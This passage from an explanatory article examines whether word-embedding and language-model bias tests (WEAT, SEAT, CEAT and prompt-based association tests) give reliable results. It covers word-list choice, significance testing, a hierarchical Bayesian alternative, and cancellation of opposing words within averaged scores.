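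The six lists differ more than their shared label suggests. One from Caliskan and colleagues has eight common words, such as "sister", "she" and "daughter". Another includes "nun", "widow", "witch" and "governess". A third contains jobs that people stereotype as female, such as "baker", "nurse" and "optometrist". Some of the variation arises because the lists measure different things, so it is unsurprising that "optometrist" and "she" differ in unpleasantness. Reviews of history books may also use words like "witch" and "widow" in grimmer contexts than romance reviews do, which could explain why the lists diverged there.

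The comparison also has no male list. A WEAT score would subtract the male words' similarity to unpleasant words, which would remove any effect that is equal for both genders, such as that of a genre full of wars. So the experiment shows that a list's closeness to unpleasant words depends on which words are in it, but it probably overstates how much a WEAT score would vary.

### Can the two lists be told apart?

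A bias test needs two word lists that differ in the intended way. Antoniak and Mimno proposed a measure called coherence to check whether the lists differ at all. It subtracts the average vector of one list from that of the other to get a direction. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to that direction and takes the difference between the two lists' mean ranks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a high value means that much of the vocabulary ranks between the two lists.

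The table gives the best and worst pairs of published lists, using 20 models trained on samples of WikiText-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles:

| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Career: executive, management… | Family: home, parents… | 0.933 |
| Asian: asian, asian, asian, asia… | Caucasian: caucasian, caucasian, white… | 0.910 |
| Female: sister, mother, aunt… | Male: brother, father, uncle… | 0.909 |
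| Female: countrywoman, sororal, witches… | Male: countryman, fraternal, wizards… | 0.375 |
| Asian surnames: cho, wong, tang… | Chinese surnames: chung, liu, wong… | 0.110 |
| Black surnames: harris, robinson, howard… | White surnames: harris, nelson, robinson… | 0.050 |

The bottom pair fails because the lists are nearly identical. Each has 20 surnames, and 19 of them are on both lists. The only difference is that the Black list has "howard" and the white list has "nelson". When the averages are subtracted, the 19 shared names cancel:

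$$\text{mean}_{\text{Black}}-\text{mean}_{\text{white}}=\frac{v_{\text{howard}}-v_{\text{nelson}}}{20}$$

The supposed racial direction is just the difference between "howard" and "nelson". This also explains the coherence figure, because the shared names contribute equally to both mean ranks. Even if "howard" and "nelson" were at opposite ends of the vocabulary, the mean ranks would differ by only a twentieth of the vocabulary, or 0.05.

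The WEAT effect size would not reveal this. If the surnames served as attribute sets, every target word's score would be one-twentieth of its score against the single pair ("howard", "nelson"). The effect size divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the factor of 20 would cancel, leaving exactly the same effect size as with one name on each side. Antoniak and Mimno take the pair as evidence that the available census data cannot be used to distinguish some American racial groups by surname.

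A low coherence score is a more reliable sign of a problem than a high score is of quality. The list that contains "asian" three times scores as high as the kinship words. Antoniak and Mimno also generated artificial lists from a random word and its four nearest neighbours, and some of the highest scores came from meaningless contrasts, such as "mile, miles, yards" against "example, instance, purposes". Some separation is guaranteed because the measure ranks words along a direction that those same words define. Coherence also averages the ranks within each list, so it can miss a single opposing word as easily as a signed mean can.

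### Order, similarity and frequency

Methods that use pairs of words, such as the principal component behind Direct Bias, also depend on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno tested this on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from 2016, using the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. With the original pairs, the first principal component dominated, with "herself", "her" and "she" at one end and "his", "himself" and "baseball" at the other. After they shuffled the pairs, so that "woman" went with "his" and "daughter" with "he", no component dominated, and "father" and "mother" appeared at the same end.

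The shuffled lists contain the same words, so the average of the ten differences is the same in any order. But the principal component depends on how the individual differences vary. The difference between "woman" and "his" reflects grammar as well as gender, and that extra variation can outweigh the part the pairs share. WEAT averages each attribute set separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

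Most concepts have no obviously correct set of word pairs. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled word pairs for social class, such as ("richest", "poorest"), the first component explained more of the variation than with the original pairs. Shuffling lists of Chinese and Hispanic surnames made no significant difference. A large share of explained variation is therefore poor evidence that a set of pairs represents its concept well.

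Similar lists also cause problems. Among the artificial lists in WikiText, the more similar two lists were, the less of the variation the first component tended to explain (correlation −0.67). If two lists are nearly alike, subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise. Choosing lists that are further apart can help, but it can also favor caricatures. Two published contrasts between Black and white people used first names and "roles" respectively. The role lists were more distinct from each other and explained more of the variation. The Black roles were "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless", and the white ones included "manager", "executive" and "hillbilly".

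Antoniak and Mimno ran no experiment that isolates the effect of word frequency. They cite earlier findings, including the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that attribute words need to be about equally common. They also cite a study in which names and pronouns gave different directions, some of which tracked an unintended quality such as age.

### What another team could reproduce

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and emails with Antoniak. They confirmed that different lists of female words give very different similarities to unpleasantness. They also confirmed that shuffling the gender pairs blurs the gender direction. In their version, "she" and "his" ended up next to each other at the same end. Similar lists had lower coherence in all four collections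 of text.

Antoniak and Mimno plotted the link between similarity and explained variation only for WikiText, and wrote that the trends were similar in their other texts. When van der Togt and colleagues repeated the analysis, they found the link in WikiText and the *New York Times*, but in the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive. They also could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes. They counted 228,318 different words in WikiText, while the original paper reports 546,828, and they note that their count is much closer to the official figure.

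These discrepancies do not overturn the main finding, because the variation among lists appeared again with independently written code. But they limit the advice researchers can draw from it. Whether similar lists weaken a principal component depends on the text, so a list that passes the check in one collection needs to be checked again in another.

### Does a list from psychology need no further checks?

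Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published Implicit Association Tests (IATs), and a defender could argue that psychologists have already validated those lists. One clear advantage of borrowing them is that psychologists chose the words before anyone had seen the vectors, so nobody could have picked them to produce a particular WEAT result, as in the "door" and "curtain" example.

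There is also good evidence that the choice of words hardly matters in many IATs. *The good and the bad* (Axt, Feng and Bar-Anan, 2021) covered 13 tests of attitudes and more than 60,000 participants. In these tests, people sort words under the labels "Good" and "Bad" while also sorting, for example, pictures of Black and white people. In the first study, each session used eight positive and eight negative words drawn at random from a pool of 64. Across ten tests, including or excluding any one word changed the average effect size by at most 0.02.

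They then built one set from the best-performing words, such as "friend" and "rotten", and another from the worst, such as "triumph" and "annoy". Across seven tests, the two sets did not differ reliably in internal consistency or in how well the results matched people's stated attitudes. With the better words, only the race test showed a clearer difference between the groups of participants it should distinguish.

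The third study went further. Some participants sorted only the words "good" and "bad", and others sorted only the letters Q and Z, with instructions to pretend that Q meant any good word and Z any bad word. The table gives the correlation between the test results and people's stated attitudes:

| Topic | Q and Z | "Good" and "bad" | Eight words of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
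| Urban or rural | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Meat or vegetables | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sexuality | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Race | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weight | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The test worked best overall with real words, but it worked even with meaningless letters. Axt and colleagues conclude that the category labels matter far more than the words people sort under them.

That conclusion undermines the defence of WEAT, because WEAT has no labels. A person who sees "Einstein" under the heading "Science" knows to treat it as a science word. An embedding test uses only the word's vector, which reflects every context in which "Einstein" occurs, including sentences that call him "he". If a researcher replaced the pleasant words with the letter Q, WEAT would measure associations with that letter. The IAT is robust because people supply the concept, whereas WEAT represents it only through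 the words on the list.

*Implicit association tests* (Hogenboom, 2023) describes psychologists' guidelines that call for familiar words that people can classify in under 800 milliseconds with an error rate below 10%. "Einstein" may well pass as a science word, but the criteria concern how easily people sort a word, not where its vector lies. Greenwald and colleagues published these guidelines in 2021, four years after Caliskan and colleagues had reused the older lists.

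Axt and colleagues tested people using words for good and bad, and they caution that word choice may matter more in tests of stereotypes, such as those about gender and science. They also review experiments in which badly confounded words changed the result. Participants showed more favourable attitudes to women when the positive words were stereotypically female, like "beautiful", than when they were stereotypically male, like "independent". A man's name on a list of science words is a similar confound in a test of gender.

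### Recent studies that vary the words

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 build a check on word choice into their method. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) measures how strongly words for home, work and politics lean male or female in Japanese text from different years. For each year it resamples both the topic words and the gender words 1,000 times, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time.

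With eight words, a given word is missing from about a third of such resamples, since (7/8)⁸ = 0.34. In the science example above, nearly all the resamples without the word at −0.12 would lean male, and the researcher would see from the wide spread that the direction is unstable. But resampling only reuses words already on the list, so it can't show what somebody else's list would have given.

When a target list is very long, no single word can have much effect on the result. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) correlated the gender lean of about 40,000 English words with people's ratings of how concrete each word is. Abstract words leaned more male in 11 of 12 language models, with a small reversal in the twelfth. But a long target list does not prevent errors caused by a poor choice of attribute words.

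*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), which studies language models that fill in missing words, describes its method as "slightly sensitive" to the choice of gendered attribute words. Bias scores were lower with seven common gender pairs than with the full set of 94, and a couple of results were no longer significant. The choice of sentence around the words mattered much more, as the method detected bias with only one of the two types of template.

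The strongest evidence that wording matters little comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), in which a language model writes positive and negative variants of a concept and inserts them into a hiring task. Generating new variants three times for each of nine concepts gave bias estimates with an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points. Variation of that size is too small to cast doubt on a bias of five points, but it could account for a bias of half a point. The estimates are also averages over about 1,336 inputs per concept, far more material than an eight-word list provides.

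New variants from the same generator are likely to resemble one another. The results are less reassuring when the replacement is of a different kind. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models. They signalled the user's race by a first name, an explicit description, earlier conversations or dialect, and recorded how each signal changed the answers.

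Three lists of names from different sources, with little overlap, changed the answers in almost the same way (correlation about 0.99). Names and explicit descriptions agreed less well (0.84), and dialect agreed poorly with everything else (0.49). The direction of the bias could also depend on the signal used. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than white users with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

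The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because within the name condition the changes for Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99. The models may have been responding mainly to the presence of a name. If so, any two lists of names would agree, whether or not the names conveyed race.

A check with alternative lists is therefore more informative if the lists contain different kinds of words. For example, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses a main list of 21 words for each gender that mixes pronouns, family roles and adjectives. It then repeats the analysis with one list of only roles and pronouns and another of only first names.

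## Can a significance test reveal the disagreement?

A small p-value for a WEAT effect size means that few of the possible splits of the target words (12,870 for two lists of eight) separate the scores as well as the real lists do. The permutation test doesn't check whether the words on each list agree.

### Significant results with opposing words

In the earlier example, every word scores +1 or −1. All the words in Y score −1, and so does any opposing word in X. All the +1 words are in X, so no other split can score higher. Another split can match the real one only if it keeps all the +1 words in the first group.

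| Opposing words in X (of 8) | Splits that do at least as well | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 165 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 495 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 1,287 | 0.10 |

With four opposing words, X is evenly divided and has no overall lean, yet the result is still significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The test correctly detects a difference between X and Y, but if X is a list of science words, the result is not evidence that science leans male.

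The test can also miss disagreement. Suppose X has four words at +0.10 and four at −0.10, while all eight words in Y score 0. Both lists have a mean of 0, and the p-value is 0.63. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, note that a permutation test on the difference of two means has no power to detect a difference between distributions with the same mean. Their method also works for variances, so a researcher could test whether one list's scores are more spread out than the other's. But that test would miss the disagreement if both lists were equally divided, and it could give a significant result when all the scores have the same sign but differ in size.

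The attribute words stay the same in every split, so the p-value doesn't show what result other attribute words would have given. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore find "door" more male than "curtain" using one pair of attribute words and more female using another, with a p-value of 0 both times.

Those zeros are also a mistake in counting. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements, so the count has to include it. If *b* of the *m* other arrangements do at least as well, the p-value is:

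$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Two one-word lists can be rearranged in only one way, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5 and the test can't be significant. With three words in each list, the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, and only longer lists can go below that. The table above includes the real split.

### What the p-value does not measure

The 2024 thesis *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* describes WEAT's p-value as the probability that the two lists do not differ, and therefore that the word category is not biased. This is backwards, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the lists do not differ, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the null hypothesis as the absence of significant bias, but in the example with a p-value of 0.63, every word in X leans one way or the other.

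An embedding has no test subjects, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledged in their draft that they could not observe variation between people or trials. All the variation is between words, and the test treats those words as interchangeable.

Words on a themed list are not interchangeable with words on another list, because researchers choose them for their similarity. Words with similar vectors get similar scores on any contrast, even a meaningless one. For a contrast in a random direction, the correlation between two words' scores equals their cosine similarity. Suppose the average cosine is 0.3 between words on the same list and 0.1 between words on different lists. The gap between two eight-word lists then varies more than the test allows for, by a factor of:

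$$\sqrt{1+\frac{8(0.3-0.1)}{1-0.3}}=1.81$$

With these invented cosines and normally distributed scores, random contrasts would give a p-value below 0.05 about 17% of the time, instead of 5%. Swinger and colleagues' rotation test avoids this problem because it preserves how similar the words are to one another.

### Does averaging create false confidence?

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to running any test on averages. A word-level score is already an average of many cosines, and WEAT then averages the scores. They argue that averaging discards the sample size, which matters because 10 out of 20 is stronger evidence than 2 out of 4, even though the proportion is the same. It also discards variation, because averages vary less than the numbers that go into them.

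The second complaint is a real problem for the effect size. Suppose individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, about what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found for neutral words. With eight attribute words on each side, random variation gives the word-level scores a standard deviation of 0.04. With 32 on each side, this falls to 0.02. If the gap between the two target lists is 0.02 in both cases, the effect size rises from 0.49 to 0.89 only because the attribute lists are longer.

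They simulated data with no bias to show that averaging also produces misleading significance. Each of 16 target words got eight random cosines with the A attributes and eight with the B attributes, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. They deliberately picked an unusual sample, with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27. Then they drew 10,000 new samples and reported that around 38% had an effect size at least as extreme.

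The 38% figure is impossible under the model that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe. If it were correct, many published WEAT results would be nearly worthless, since Caliskan and colleagues reported effect sizes of 1.06 for maths against arts and 1.24 for science against arts.

To see why, take any 16 scores and rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, which changes no effect size. Call the rescaled scores *zᵢ*, and give each word a label *εᵢ* of +1 if a split puts it in the first group and −1 if it goes in the second. The effect size of the split is:

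$$d=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\varepsilon_i z_i$$

Of the 15 other words, seven share a given word's label and eight don't, so the product of two different labels averages −1/15 over all the splits. The squared scores add up to 16, and the products of different scores add up to −16, because the scores themselves add up to 0. The average squared effect size is therefore:

$$\overline{d^2}=\frac{1}{64}\left(16+\frac{16}{15}\right)=\frac{4}{15}=0.267$$

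If a split has an effect size of at least 1.27 in either direction, the square of that effect size is at least 1.61. If more than 17% of the splits were that extreme, they alone would push the average square above 0.267. So the share can't exceed 17%, whatever the 16 scores are. In the simulation, all the words come from the same distribution, so the real split is no more likely to be extreme than any other. The 17% limit therefore also applies to the share of simulated samples with an effect size that extreme.

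The true share is much lower. With normally distributed scores, an effect size converts to an ordinary t-value with 14 degrees of freedom:

$$t=d\sqrt{\frac{14}{4-d^2}}=1.27\sqrt{\frac{14}{2.39}}=3.08$$

A t-value at least this far from zero occurs by chance 0.8% of the time, or 0.6% with the sample standard deviation. About 38% of bias-free samples would have an effect size beyond 0.47, not 1.27.

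For maths against arts, the same method gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017, or 0.014 if the effect size of 1.06 uses the sample standard deviation. Both are close to the 0.018 that Caliskan and colleagues published from their permutation test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak have made their code public, so it should be possible to find out where the 38% came from.

Nor does their simulation show that significant results are too easy to get. Chung and Romano explain that a permutation test has exactly the intended rate of false positives when both groups come from the same distribution, as they do here. (If only the means are equal, the rate can be wrong, although equal group sizes correct this in large samples.)

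Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also ran t-tests on the individual cosines in their unusual sample. The X and Y words differed significantly in their similarity to the A attributes (p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.061), but not to the B attributes (p = 0.22). They took this as a sign that there was little reason to see a bias. But WEAT combines the two differences. Under their model, the test statistic has a standard deviation of 0.16, so 0.39 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and the combined p-value is about 0.015, not far from the 0.008 for the averaged scores. The apparent significance therefore came mostly from their choice of an unusual sample, and averaging contributed little.

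### What individual cosines and control words add

The rest of their case doesn't depend on the simulation. They plotted the cosine distance from single target words to every attribute word and found wide variation. For "muslim", the nearest attributes tended to be stereotypes of Muslims, followed by stereotypes of other religions, and then by the control words. For "priest", the nearest attributes were ordinary words about people, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

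A few of their figures for religion show how much variation an average can hide. "Muslim" has a distance of 0.52 from "uneducated", which is on the list of stereotypes of Muslims. But it is closer to "conservative" (0.45), which is on the Christian list. "Quran" has a distance of 1.12 from "dirty", another stereotype of Muslims, so those two words are slightly less similar than unrelated words would be.

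The control words were neutral words, such as "hamburger" and "pencils", and non-stereotypical words about people. Manzini and colleagues had no control words when they took a MAC of 0.859 for religion as a sign of bias. That value corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.14. In the Reddit embedding they used, 44% of the cosines between neutral words and religious words were further from zero than that, so those comparisons would also look biased by this standard.

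Control lists need checking too. The neutral list includes "parable", "epistles", "mystical" and "eid", which are not neutral in a test about religion. They make the controls look closer to religious words than they should, though the effect is probably small because the list is long.

### The hierarchical model

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak built a Bayesian model instead of using a single score. The model combines assumptions about which values are plausible (the prior) with data to give a range of probable values (the posterior). The data are the individual distances between words. For religion, 15 target words and 11 stereotype words give 165 distances, plus the distances to the control words.

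1. Each distance comes from a normal distribution around a mean that depends on the target word and the type of attribute.
2. Each target word *w* has four such means: *a* for stereotypes associated with its own group, *d* for stereotypes of a different group, *h* for human control words and *n* for neutral ones.
3. The words' means for each type come from a shared distribution, for example:

$$a_w\sim\text{Normal}(\bar a,\sigma_a)$$

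4. The four overall means, such as *ā*, have a prior centred on 1, the distance between unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The spreads, such as *σₐ*, have an exponential prior with rate 2, which puts their average at 0.5.
5. Fitting the model gives a posterior for each overall mean and for each word's own means. The researchers report 89% intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain 89% of the posterior probability.

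If there were bias, they would expect *a* to be smaller than *d*, *h* and *n*. As a check, they compared the model's predictions with the actual distances for religion in the Reddit embedding, and about 90% of the distances fell within the 89% intervals.

The shared distribution in step 3 pulls each word's estimate towards the others, and the pull is stronger when there is less data. If individual distances have a standard deviation *σ* and a word has *k* attributes of one type, the weight on the word's own average is approximately:

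$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma^2/k}$$

Suppose *σ* is 0.2, *σₐ* is 0.1 and the overall mean is 0.90. A word with an average distance of 0.60 from four attributes gets a weight of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.75. With 16 attributes, the estimate would be 0.66. Pulling estimates toward the mean protects against reading too much into a few numbers, which matters here because each religion has only three or four stereotype words. But it also moves an opposing word closer to the rest of its list, so a real exception can look weaker than it is.

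The model has no term for the individual attribute word. If "hairy" is far from every religious word, that one fact affects 15 distances, which the model treats as separate pieces of evidence. Some of its intervals may therefore be too narrow.

### What the model found

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to embeddings of Google News, GloVe and Reddit text:

| Word lists | Embedding | Finding |
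|---|---|---|
| Maths and arts | Reddit | No sign of systematic differences |
| Flowers and insects | All three | Associated words somewhat closer, but hardly closer than neutral words |
| Religion | All three | Associated stereotypes not systematically closer than other religions' stereotypes |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | Associated stereotypes not systematically closer than other groups' stereotypes |
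| Race | Reddit | All stereotypes closer than the controls, with no clear difference between associated and other stereotypes |
| Gender | Google News, GloVe | Stereotypes of both genders about equally close, and much closer than neutral words |
| Gender | Reddit | Stereotypes of both genders at about 0.6 and controls at about 0.9 |

They say most of the maths and arts words were missing from the other two embeddings. This is odd, because Caliskan and colleagues calculated effect sizes for those lists in both GloVe and Google News vectors.

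Results for individual words were less uniform. Some target words were closer to another group's stereotypes than to their own group's. Only the gender words in Google News and Reddit showed noticeable differences, and in Reddit some were slightly closer to the opposite gender's stereotypes. A single score for the list would not show these opposing words.

The intervals were fairly wide, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak compared groups by checking whether their intervals overlapped, which they admit is crude. Two intervals can overlap even when the means clearly differ. Suppose one mean has an interval from 0.75 to 0.85 and the other from 0.83 to 0.93. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for their difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.15, which excludes zero. An interval for *d* − *a* would have been a direct test of the difference.

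The model was more informative about debiasing. Manzini and colleagues' strongest method raised the MAC for religion in the Reddit embedding from 0.859 to 0.934, with a p-value of 0.0000003. In the model's estimates, the method moved all the attribute types to about where the neutral words had been, including the human control words, which had not needed correcting. It reversed which stereotypes were closer to "christian" and "jew" but left the differences between attribute types unchanged for "muslim". The p-value reflects the average shift in distance, so it could be tiny even though the method did not reduce the bias against "muslim".

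### Weak evidence is not evidence of no bias

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the short lists researchers typically use usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. Short lists produce wide intervals whether or not a bias exists, so this does not mean that the embeddings are unbiased. In the flowers and insects test, for example, the model showed only small differences, even though hardly anyone doubts that people write about flowers more pleasantly than about insects, and WEAT separated the two lists with an effect size of 1.50.

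Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and intervals for showing that an effect is negligible. The researcher first has to decide which range of effects counts as negligible. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* explains that the whole interval must then lie inside that range.

Eight-word lists can rarely meet this standard. Suppose the word-level scores within each list have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a researcher regards any gap below 0.02 as negligible. Even if the observed gap is zero, the 90% interval runs from −0.044 to +0.044. Narrowing the interval to within ±0.02 would take 35 words per list.

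Passing the equivalence test would still establish only that the two lists have similar means. If each list contained equally strong male and female words, the lists could pass even if every word were biased. To rule that out, a researcher needs an interval for each word, which the hierarchical model can provide.

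## Do sentence encoders and large language models have the same problem?

Static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so "nurse" has one score for a given set of attribute words. Newer language models compute a vector each time a word appears, and the surrounding words affect the result. "Nurse" gets one vector in "the nurse took my pulse" and another in "she will nurse him back to health", which helps separate senses that a static embedding blends together. But to give a word a single score, a researcher must first choose which sentences to put it in and which of the model's numbers to use.

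These models process text in layers, and each layer produces its own vectors. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) compared bias tests for such models. It summed the vectors from all layers for ELMo, an early model, but used only those from the top layer for BERT. Researchers can also use one vector for the whole sentence instead of the word's own vector.

Spelling affects a model's input before the first layer, because a tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually kept whole and rare ones are split into fragments. In a case-sensitive model, "nurse" and "Nurse" may be two different pieces, and "NURSE" may be split into several fragments. A word therefore stays in the test, whereas WEFE can drop it, but if the word is split, the researcher has to build its vector from the first fragment, the last one or an average of them all. Models that lower-case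 their input treat all three spellings alike.

If a study puts a word *w* into *K* sentences, the natural word-level score is the average over those sentences:

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(w,\text{sentence}_k)$$

Opposite signs can cancel here too, before any averaging over the list.

### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

In 2019, May and colleagues extended WEAT to sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word from the WEAT lists into several templates that have little meaning of their own, giving sentences such as "This is Katie." It then applies WEAT's formulas to the sentence vectors. The proof that an effect size of zero can hide biased words also holds for SEAT, because the proof depends only on the formula.

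May and colleagues tested seven encoders and found that sentence versions of a test tended to give more significant results than word versions, but smaller effect sizes. The templates may explain some of the difference in significance. If two lists of eight words have normally distributed scores and an effect size of 0.8, the one-sided p-value is about 0.06. If each word is then put into five templates that don't change its score, the effect size is still 0.8, but each list now has 40 sentences and the p-value falls to about 0.0001. This happens because the test treats five near-identical sentences about the same word as if they were independent evidence.

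Some results made little sense. The maths-against-arts and science-against-arts tests measure nearly the same stereotype with lists of the same size, so their p-values should be similar. But in the early GPT model, the maths test had a p-value of 0.89 and the science test had a very different one. The two tests also gave conflicting results in BERT and in an encoder called GenSen. In ELMo, p-values fell across three tests on European American and African American names as the lists got shorter, when they should have risen.

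May and colleagues concluded that the encoder may not represent the words on a list as one coherent concept, so a bias found with one list may not appear with other words for the same concept. They suggested this could be because the templates are less neutral than they look or because cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity for sentence vectors.

### A coding error and other choices

Husse and Spitz traced part of this to an error in the original SEAT code, which had retrieved ELMo vectors that represented characters instead of whole words. A later variant of the test reused the code and inherited the error.

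The table shows the effect sizes for one test, which compares male and female names with career and family words. GloVe scored 1.81 on it. "Word in template" is the later variant, which uses the target word's vector instead of the sentence's vector. CEAT, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, uses sentences from Reddit. OPT and BLOOM are language models from 2022.

| Method | ELMo, published | ELMo, rerun | BERT, published | BERT, rerun | GPT-2, rerun | OPT | BLOOM |
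|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.34 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Word in template | −0.10 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| CEAT | 1.31 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The published ELMo results contradicted each other, but after the correction all three methods agree. The correction also weakens May and colleagues' argument, because the falling p-values came from the faulty ELMo vectors. Husse and Spitz's main comparison includes only one of those three tests, so it doesn't settle whether the pattern disappears. The mismatch between maths and science in BERT, GenSen and GPT doesn't depend on ELMo.

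The error doesn't explain everything. Husse and Spitz say their SEAT results for BERT diverge slightly from the published ones, probably because they used cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model. But on the career test, the effect size went from −0.34 to 1.05, which reverses the conclusion.

The first two methods in the table differ only in whether they use the sentence's vector or the word's. Across the eight bias tests, their scores for BERT had a correlation of −0.44. That figure is imprecise with so few tests, but two versions of one measure should have a strong positive correlation. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors because sentence vectors gave fewer significant results and smaller effect sizes.

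CEAT was designed to show how much the context matters. It draws one sentence per word, calculates an effect size, and repeats this 10,000 times. The result is a whole distribution of effect sizes, but the headline figure is a weighted mean with the signs kept:

$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here *dᵢ* is the effect size of one sample and *vᵢ* is its weight, which is larger for more precise samples. BLOOM's 0.00 could come from 10,000 effect sizes near zero, or from large positive and negative ones that cancel. The significance test applies only to the mean, and with so many samples, even GPT-2's 0.03 is significant.

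The choice of words also mattered. A fourth method has BERT fill in a blank and compares the probabilities of different words. Its published score for flowers and insects was 0.87, using a simplified word list. With simplified lists, Husse and Spitz got 0.41, or 0.63 if they didn't convert nouns to adjectives. They got 0.17 with only the words that BERT's tokeniser keeps whole, and 0.09 with the full lists.

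The form of a word may have changed the sign of some scores. Two CEAT tests on stereotypes of African American women had published scores of −0.19 and −0.14 in GPT-2, but the reruns gave 0.48 and 0.30. Husse and Spitz attribute the difference to their use of compound words such as "fried-chicken", which the original study had shortened to "chicken". They didn't test that change separately.

When a word was split into fragments, using the first fragment, the last or the average made no apparent difference to the results. This suggests that list scores don't depend much on the choice, but individual words could still change direction and offset one another.

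### Asking a model to sort the words

Companies often don't give outsiders access to their models' internal vectors, and a survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), describes a shift towards tests that use prompts. The most widely copied of these tests comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which *PNAS* published in its final version in 2025.

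The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, half from each of two themes, and two names or group labels. The model has to write one of the two labels after each word. In the science test, the words are seven sciences and seven humanities subjects, and the labels might be "girl" and "boy". With *N* for the number of words, the score is:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(\text{girl, humanities})}{N(\text{girl})}+\frac{N(\text{boy, science})}{N(\text{boy})}-1$$

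The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is supposed to mean no bias. Bai and colleagues ran 21 such tests, on race, gender, religion and health, on eight models that included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. With four versions of each test and 50 runs per version, this came to 33,600 prompts. On average the models gave stereotyped answers in 19 of the 21 tests.

The score is an average over words, some of which oppose the stereotype. In an answer that Bai and colleagues call typical, GPT-4 gave "boy" five of the seven sciences, but it gave "biology" and "chemistry" to "girl" and "philosophy" and "history" to "boy". Those four of the 14 words oppose the stereotype, and the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

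The supporting information for *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, the journal version by Bai, Wang and colleagues, includes another science answer, this time with the labels "son" and "daughter". All seven sciences went to "son" and all seven humanities to "daughter", for a score of 1. So the same four words pointed in the opposite direction with a different gender pair. These are single answers, and the supporting information doesn't name the model for the second one, so chance, the instruction or the model could also explain the difference.

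In some ways this score is easier to interpret than WEAT's effect size. It reaches 1 only when every word gets the expected label, whereas an effect size can reach its maximum even if all the words lean male. But the forced choice hides how strong a preference is, because a model can write the same label whether its preference is weak or strong.

Like WEAT, the score compares two lists only with each other. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare models with and without step-by-step reasoning. It describes a version of the score that divides by the length of each word list instead of by the number of words each label received. With that version, a model that gave all 14 subjects to "boy" would score 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

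### Two zeros that mean different things

Bai and colleagues average the 50 runs of each test, and here their published figures reveal a clear case of cancellation. These two results come from tests that pair European and other names with pleasant and unpleasant words:

| Model and names | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Hispanic names | −0.002 | −0.003 to −0.002 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Asian names, reworded instruction | −0.002 | −0.282 to 0.277 |

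GPT-4's interval is so narrow that every run must have scored close to zero, probably because each name received an even mix of pleasant and unpleasant words. For Claude 3 Opus, the interval extends 0.28 either side of the mean. If all 50 runs produced an answer, the standard deviation of the scores is

$$\frac{0.28}{1.96}\times\sqrt{50}=1.01$$

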